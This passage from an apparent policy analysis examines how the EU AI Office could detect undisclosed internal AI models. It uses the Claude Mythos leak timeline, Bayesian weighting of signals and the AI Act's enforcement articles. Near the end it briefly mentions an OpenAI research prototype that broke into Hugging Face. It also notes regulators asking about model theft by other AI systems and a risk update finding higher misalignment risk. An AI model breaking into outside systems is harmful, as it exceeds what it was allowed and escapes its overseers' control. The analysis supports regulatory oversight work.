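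The report also lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including the wide deployment, even internally, of a newly fine-tuned model that Anthropic had not assessed, and a model with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. Any careful company that trains new models would have written such a list at the time, even though in hindsight it looks like a description of what was about to happen.

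The new scaling policy was weak evidence too. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi finds it remarkable that Anthropic left hacking out of the policy's main risk categories when it already knew about a model with exceptional hacking ability, but outsiders could make that criticism only after they had heard of the model. Anthropic presented the policy as based on more than two years' experience with earlier versions, which was a plausible reason to revise it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that the policy was the fifth version since September 2023. The February risk report lists 19 Claude models over roughly the same period, so almost any revision would have fallen close to a model launch.

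METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) could have given outsiders little evidence, because METR published it on 8 May, a month after the announcement. METR does not say in the review whether its reviewers knew about the model in March. They had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

Staff had been using the model for weeks, so some may have hinted at it online, but vague hints would have been weak evidence. Compute data would not have helped, because the best public estimates of Anthropic's chips were for the end of 2025, and much of the training must have happened before 24 February.

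### The leak in March

On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless a user changed the setting (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model and that the model was larger than the Opus models and far ahead of any other model at hacking.

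Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and one at the University of Cambridge, found the documents separately. Their agreement is good evidence that the files were there, but both looked at the same data store, so it adds no evidence that the contents were true. The draft was persuasive because a hoaxer would have had to fake a great deal: it was laid out as a web page with headings and a publication date, and it was stored among thousands of routine files such as banners and logos.

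Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune that it was training and testing a new model, which it called "the most capable we've built to date", and blamed the leak on human error. The public learned of the model 12 days before the announcement and 30 days after staff started using it. Neither the draft nor the confirmation gave the date of the model's first internal use or its training compute, and a regulator would have needed at least the training compute to apply the EU threshold.

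The second leak, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, came after Anthropic had confirmed that the model existed, so it added almost nothing to the evidence for the model's existence. An observer who counted it as a second sign of a hidden model would have mistaken evidence of the company's carelessness for evidence of the model.

### The dispute over Anthropic's reporting

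After the announcement, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether Anthropic had broken its own policy by not discussing the model's risks earlier. The most detailed post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, examines the policy's rules for public and internal deployment separately.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of any publicly deployed model that was significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The post's author thinks Anthropic probably broke this rule. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule as a reason for discussing the model's risks, which suggests it regarded the limited release in April as a public deployment. But its launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had received access weeks earlier. The author sees no principled reason to treat these companies'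 access as private if access for about 40 further organisations counted as public.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and only the chosen organisations could use this one. On this view, the passage in the system card was probably left over from an earlier document or plan. Another commenter complained that Anthropic repeatedly implies a broad commitment, then retreats to a narrower reading when people hold it to the broad one. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but under it the policy has no rule for a model that a company shares with only a few outsiders.

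The 30-day rule on internal models is more relevant to detection. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, the deadline would have been 25 March. Anthropic published on 7 April, so it complied with the rule only if it made that determination on or after 9 March, or never made it. The policy did not specify when the company had to decide.

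It is also unclear whether the model met the condition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with the announcement, puts the overall risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". When the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, it answered that there was a strong case that the rule applied. Its reasons were that "above and beyond" calls for a comparison with earlier models and that Anthropic had found the risk higher. The author was less sure, since a very low risk might not be "significant" even if it had risen. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, changed the comparison to models covered by an earlier risk report, but the earliest possible deadline had passed by then.

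Other users asked whether the February report should have covered the model, since staff apparently gained access on the day it was published. Some wondered whether Anthropic had arranged the dates to avoid covering it. One objection is that a company trying to keep the model out of the report could have delayed internal access by a day, instead of leaving the order of events in doubt. Anthropic does not appear to have replied in these discussions.

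Whoever is right, the dispute makes Anthropic's silence weaker evidence that it has no undisclosed model. If the company could follow its policy and still use a much stronger model for 42 days without publishing anything about its risks, then silence is nearly as likely when such a model exists as when it doesn't. Honest mistakes weaken the evidence further. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it in an August report. The same report revised the verdict on misalignment that Anthropic had given in February.

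### Judging the signals without hindsight

On 25 March, the day before the leak, an outsider wants to know whether Anthropic has an internal model clearly stronger than Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that it uses its frontier models internally before release, which helps in estimating a starting probability. If a company launches a better model every twelve weeks and uses each one internally for four weeks first, it has a stronger internal model a third of the time. That gives a starting probability of 33 per cent, or odds of 0.5.

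The ratios below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that no internal model beats Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | Strong evidence in February, but a new model could have entered use since |
| New scaling policy | 1.2 | Companies revise policies for many reasons |
| Vague staff hints, if there were any | 1.2 | Staff also talk up ordinary products |
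| METR's review | 1 | It concerned a published report on a public model |
| Compute data | 1 | None covered the right weeks |

Multiplying these gives odds of 0.36, or a probability of about 26 per cent. On 25 March, an outsider who weighed the public evidence carefully would have been slightly less suspicious than one who knew only how often Anthropic launches models. If a draft like the leaked one is 100 times more probable when the model exists than when it doesn't, the leak raised the probability to 97 per cent overnight, even before Anthropic's confirmation.

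So only one signal, an accidentally leaked announcement, would have justified real suspicion without hindsight, and it depended on Anthropic's plan to launch the model. Such a leak could not have exposed Model 1, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and not expected to be widely deployed even inside the company.

One case cannot show how often internal models leak. Even if only one in twenty leaked, a single case would have a 5 per cent chance of being a leak, so the true rate could be almost anything. People also study Claude Mythos Preview partly because it leaked and partly because Anthropic published the dates, which biases the sample. Nobody can draw up the same timeline for a model that is still secret. The case doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because that would require knowing how often a new policy or a burst of staff enthusiasm had appeared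 when there was no stronger model. Compute accounting remains untested because nobody had suitable data for those weeks.

A regulator could gradually replace the guesses with measurements. Each month, it would record the probability that each company had a stronger internal model, and the ratio it gave each signal. When a company later published when internal use began, as Anthropic did here, the regulator could check its earlier estimates. If the models it had rated at 30 per cent turned out to exist about 30 per cent of the time, it would have some reason to trust its ratios. These checks would mostly cover models that companies went on to release, so the estimates would remain least reliable for models like Model 2.

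## What the AI Office can do with a suspicion

Indirect evidence usually gives the AI Office only a probability, often a modest one, that a company has an undisclosed model. The office can question the company on that basis, but it needs stronger evidence to order the company to change anything or to fine it for failing to notify the Commission.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had formal powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these powers as requests for information, access to models, corrective measures and fines. An alert from outside experts and a formal designation could also matter for an undisclosed model.

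| Step | What must come first | Use against an undisclosed internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Gives the office a reasoned suspicion |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess the provider's compliance | Makes the company say whether the model exists |
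| Designation (Article 52(1)) | Awareness of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not notified | Puts the model formally in the strictest class |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Lets the office test a model it can identify |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | For safety measures, serious concern after an evaluation | Can require safeguards |
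| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a false answer | Costs up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What each step requires

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office an alert. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. An alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the provider, so the panel could send one about an unnamed model at OpenAI, but not about a developer that nobody can identify. The office can also act without an alert.

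A request for information has the lowest threshold of the AI Office's own powers. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for documents the Act requires it to keep, or for any additional information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines, but it doesn't have to give grounds for suspicion.

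Designating a model requires more evidence. Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model with systemic risk once it "becomes aware" of the model, even if the provider has not notified it. But the Commission would have to say which model it meant and be ready to show a court that the model existed and qualified as one with systemic risk. A training log from an employee might be enough, but an estimate of the company's chips would not. The company could still argue that the Act does not cover a model it never placed on the market.

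Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the company's answers were insufficient to assess its compliance, or if the office is investigating the systemic risks of a model in the strictest class. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It also needs a particular model to evaluate, so it can't use this power to find out whether an undisclosed model exists.

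Corrective measures suit products better than internal models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can request safety measures when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which achieves little for a model that was never on sale. It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the Union. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so the Commission would have to enforce it by designating the model or imposing a fine.

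*Article 101* of the AI Act (European Commission) sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring a request, giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and refusing access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's side. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to supply information, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The figures match those in Article 99(5), which applies to AI systems.

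### Whether a question is enough

On this reading of the law, weak evidence is useful because the AI Office only needs enough to justify asking the company a question. A truthful answer tells the office about the model, and if the company lies, the Commission can fine it for the lie without proving that it had a duty to notify.

Asking a company whether it has a hidden model could be more informative than most of the evidence that prompted the question. In the earlier worked example, 58 companies had disclosed no model above their highest risk tier, but 18 of them had one. Suppose the office asks all 58. Of the 18, 40 per cent admit to having the model, 50 per cent refuse to answer and 10 per cent falsely deny it. Of the other 40 companies, 90 per cent truthfully deny having such a model and 10 per cent refuse to answer on principle. A denial then lowers the probability of a hidden model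 from 31 to about 5 per cent, and a refusal raises it to 69 per cent. If 40 per cent of the companies with a hidden model lied and only 10 per cent admitted to it, a denial would still lower the probability to 17 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends on how many companies would lie. The threat of a fine is supposed to keep that number low, but the Commission can fine a company for a false answer only if it proves the answer was false. An odd compute residual can be enough to justify asking the question but far too weak to disprove the answer. In most cases the office would have to wait for an employee, a leak or a later release to expose the lie.

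A company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion would face a maximum fine of €900 million. If it thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €90 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026. A company that valued secrecy highly might accept that risk.

Besides the fine, the risk of exposure deters a company from lying. Under Article 91, only the company's authorised representatives or its lawyers can answer, and the company remains fully responsible for what its lawyers send. To lie, it would have to mislead its own lawyers or find lawyers willing to take part, and either course creates witnesses and a written record. Staff who might ignore their employer's silence about a model could object to a false statement to a regulator.

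A company could also mislead the office without saying anything plainly false. If the office asked whether it had any "general-purpose AI models" it had not notified, the company could answer no, on the theory that a model used only for research does not meet the Act's definition. The Commission might call that answer misleading, but it would then have to argue about the definition. It would do better to ask about facts, such as how much compute a training run used, whether staff use the resulting model and where those staff work.

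An honest company that disputes the office's authority could refuse to answer and defend its refusal in court. The Commission has limited means of forcing a quick reply. For AI systems, the amended Act provides for daily penalties until a company complies. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only a power to fine. The office would at least learn from a refusal that there was something to dispute, and a court could settle whether the Act covers internal models.

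Indirect evidence can therefore justify questioning a company about a suspected model, and the answer will usually be informative. The same evidence is a weaker basis for punishing the company, and the AI Office still needs direct evidence to deal with a company that is determined to lie.

### Asking for a list of every large training run

Article 91 refers to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". A company could argue from this wording that the Commission must have a particular model in mind, and that a request for a list of all large training runs is a fishing expedition. In 2016, the Court of Justice annulled a request for information that the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement in a cartel inquiry, because the Commission's reasons were too vague to show what it suspected.

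The rest of the sentence in Article 91 favours the Commission. It allows requests for information needed to assess "compliance of the provider with this Regulation", which is broader than compliance for one model. That includes the provider's duty to notify the Commission of models above the threshold, and the Commission can't detect an omission by looking only at models it already knows about. Article 91 is also a tool for routine supervision and, unlike a cartel inquiry, doesn't require a suspected infringement.

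The Commission would probably be within its powers if it sent such a request to a company that already provides a general-purpose model in the Union, as long as it explained the purpose and kept the list short. It could ask for:

- each model whose training compute, including post-training, has passed 10²⁵ FLOP since August 2025, when the duty to notify took effect
- the dates on which training began and ended
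- whether anyone has used the model other than to test it, and in which countries
- whether the company has notified the Commission, and if not, why not

All of these questions except the last are about facts. That matters because, under the Court's case law on cartels, a company must supply facts that count against it but does not have to admit to an infringement. The company could answer the last question by explaining its reading of the law.

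At this threshold, a leading company's list could include dozens of failed runs and experiments. The Commission could ask for full details only above 10²⁶ FLOP, or only for models that staff use in their work. The second option would miss a finished model that was not yet in use.

A company might also object that the Commission cannot use Article 91 to investigate models outside the Act. But whether an internal model falls outside the Act depends on facts such as who uses it, where, and for what. If the company could withhold those facts by declaring the model out of scope, it would be deciding the legal question for itself. No court has ruled on this objection. The Commission's position is weakest against a developer that has never placed a model on the Union market, because it may not be a provider.

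### Access to weights, urgent orders and time limits

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings. When the Commission requests access to a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

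Evaluators with that much access to a public model might come across an internal one, for example in a menu of models available to staff. They could not plan on this, because their access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If they noticed an unfamiliar model, the Commission could send a further request about it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, but those who know the companies best may be hard to appoint. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have worked inside leading companies under agreements with those companies, so they would have to overcome concerns about their independence. Members of the Scientific Panel are easier to appoint because the Commission can do so without an open call.

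The Commission may request information, access and measures before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it may also order interim measures at that stage, including an order that keeps a model off the market. Interim measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that appears to establish one unless the company rebuts it. A residual and a missed forecast would not meet that standard. An order that kept a product off the market would also leave an internal model running, although the wording leaves room for other kinds of order.

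A company could also challenge interim measures by arguing that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators did not give it. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92 and 101, which authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but neither article mentions interim measures.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. For requests for information, the Commission sets the deadline case by case. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers can normally see the whole unredacted file, but the Commission can withhold documents from them in exceptional cases, which could matter to an employee who had supplied one.

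The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces in full the regulation that gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts when it ends. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total cannot normally exceed ten. If a company gave a false answer in September 2026 and the Commission took no further step, it could not fine the company for that answer after September 2031. A failure to notify is arguably a continuing breach, so the period might not start until the company notified.

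### Offices in Europe and computers in the United States

Reports have differed on whether the Commission can question a company's staff. In July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, described the Commission as reserving the right to interview staff during investigations. Mondaq explains that interviews and inspections belong to the office's powers over AI systems, while requests to providers of models come under Article 91. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering premises or interviewing staff. The office can invite a provider to a structured dialogue about a model's testing and safeguards, but this does not give it the power to question a particular engineer.

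The AI Office's powers over AI systems come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. It added Article 75a to the AI Act, which lets the office enter an operator's premises in the Union, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. Some national laws require a judge's permission first. These powers cover systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms.

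An internal coding agent used by engineers in Dublin might count as such a system. The office could then inspect the Dublin premises, but only to check compliance with the duties that apply to AI systems, few of which apply to a coding agent. It would have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection. If it claimed to be checking the labels on a chatbot but searched for undisclosed models, the company would have good grounds to complain. If inspectors found a record of an undisclosed model during a genuine inspection, the office could probably use that record, because Article 75a limits the use of information to the purposes of the Act as a whole.

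Under the Act, the Commission cannot send officials to inspect computers in the United States or take copies there, because Article 75a covers only premises in the Union. But since OpenAI sells models in the Union, the Commission can require it to provide access to a model that runs in Texas, and fine it if it refuses. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to make OpenAI's cloud provider hand over its records.

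A fine based on worldwide turnover is a serious threat to a company with a large European business, but not to a developer with no customers, staff or assets in the Union, even if that developer has the more dangerous model.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission first used its powers three weeks after it received them, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Mätzler, who represents model providers in their dealings with the office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and this is the best date available. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the companies had already been sent the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna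 Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, over the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The AI Office appears to have sent two sets of requests. Mondaq reports that one went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. It covered those summaries and copyright. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security.

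Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives more detail on the safety questions. The Commission asked how companies protected their models and buildings, including against theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked what access outside evaluators had, what companies did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitored the use of their models after release.

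No published account of the questionnaires includes a question about internal models. The Commission has not published the questionnaires themselves, so they could have included one. The questions about theft might have led a company to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but the question about monitoring concerned released models. The Commission probably did not ask for a list of undisclosed models.

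The Commission may not have questioned the companies most likely to have undisclosed internal models. Virkkunen said that its requests for information did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. It has not named the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests were a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

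Mätzler notes that the Commission titled the document "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request, though it must not give a false answer. Article 91 makes no such exception. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and a company that ignored the request because of its title would risk a fine under Article 101.

### Whether the office has enough people

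The AI Office has 145 staff, and counts of the safety specialists among them vary slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen's figure of more than 40. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement. The Associated Press described these 38 as already part of the expansion, but Soares reported that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

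In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus requires the Union to give the office adequate resources, subject to the budget, but also gives it more AI systems to supervise.

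The AI Office's small staff limits how many models it can evaluate more than how many questions it can ask. The office could send the same one-page request to every large provider and read the answers within days, but it needs specialists, computing power and the company's cooperation to evaluate a single frontier model. The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, though access was voluntary until August.

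### Hungary's plan to put EU experts inside companies

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts could join a company's work while it was developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that Hungary wanted independent evaluators with security clearance, and national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of a model.

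The plan's main advantage for detecting undisclosed models is that it would not require a prior suspicion. A resident team could learn of a new model when staff started to discuss it, months before any outside signal. METR's evaluators at Anthropic may have similar visibility, but they don't report to the AI Office. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient and that governments should take over such initiatives.

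The plan would almost certainly need new law, because Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission station people in a company indefinitely or stop the company from developing a model. Most of the laboratories concerned are in the United States, where an EU team could work only if the company agreed and the American government did not object. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that several ministers supported more international cooperation on AI safety and that France's digital minister wanted Europe to take a larger role, but neither position amounts to agreement on resident inspectors.

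Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access would be enough, because companies still define many of the terms by which the office judges them. A resident team would face this problem if a company called its strongest model an "experiment" and invited the team only to meetings about "models". The paper proposes a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life at which companies make such judgements. If that list included the decision to let staff use a new model, a company would have to account for the decision whatever it called the model.

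### How soon the office should use its powers

The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says it may use formal powers when talks are not sufficient. In talks, companies may speak more freely, and both sides can clear up misunderstandings without lawyers. But Article 101 attaches its penalties to requests under Article 91, so a vague or incomplete remark in an informal meeting may carry no penalty. This is the main reason to ask about undisclosed models in a formal written request.

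Supporters of early action also argue that habits form quickly. Chloé Touzet, of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the law more seriously once the Commission was asking questions, but offers no measurements to support this. The team enforcing that law was also larger and more experienced than the AI Office.

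Companies can object that a list of their training runs is a valuable secret. The list would reveal how fast they are progressing and how much they are spending, and a leak from the Commission could help competitors or foreign governments. The Act obliges officials to keep such information confidential, but that does not protect it from hackers. The best response is for the AI Office to request only what it needs to decide whether to investigate further, which is approximate compute, dates and the countries of use. It doesn't need the model's design, training data or weights.

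A modest request is also easier to justify as proportionate. A company knows what it has trained, so it could answer with little effort, and the office has no less intrusive way to get reliable information. Heavier powers are harder to justify. Demanding a model's weights because of a missed forecast would expose the company to a serious security risk on evidence that is often wrong. The office should have an evasive answer, a credible document or an incident before it demands them.

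The political objection is more serious, because most of the companies concerned are American. After the Commission decided in July to fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine over an internal model that had never left California would invite a similar reaction, and the legal case for it would be doubtful. The same question sent to American, European and Chinese providers is much harder to present as an attack on American business.

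Waiting for an incident is also risky, because companies can build and retire internal models without announcing either. By the time the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, OpenAI had already shut down the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face.
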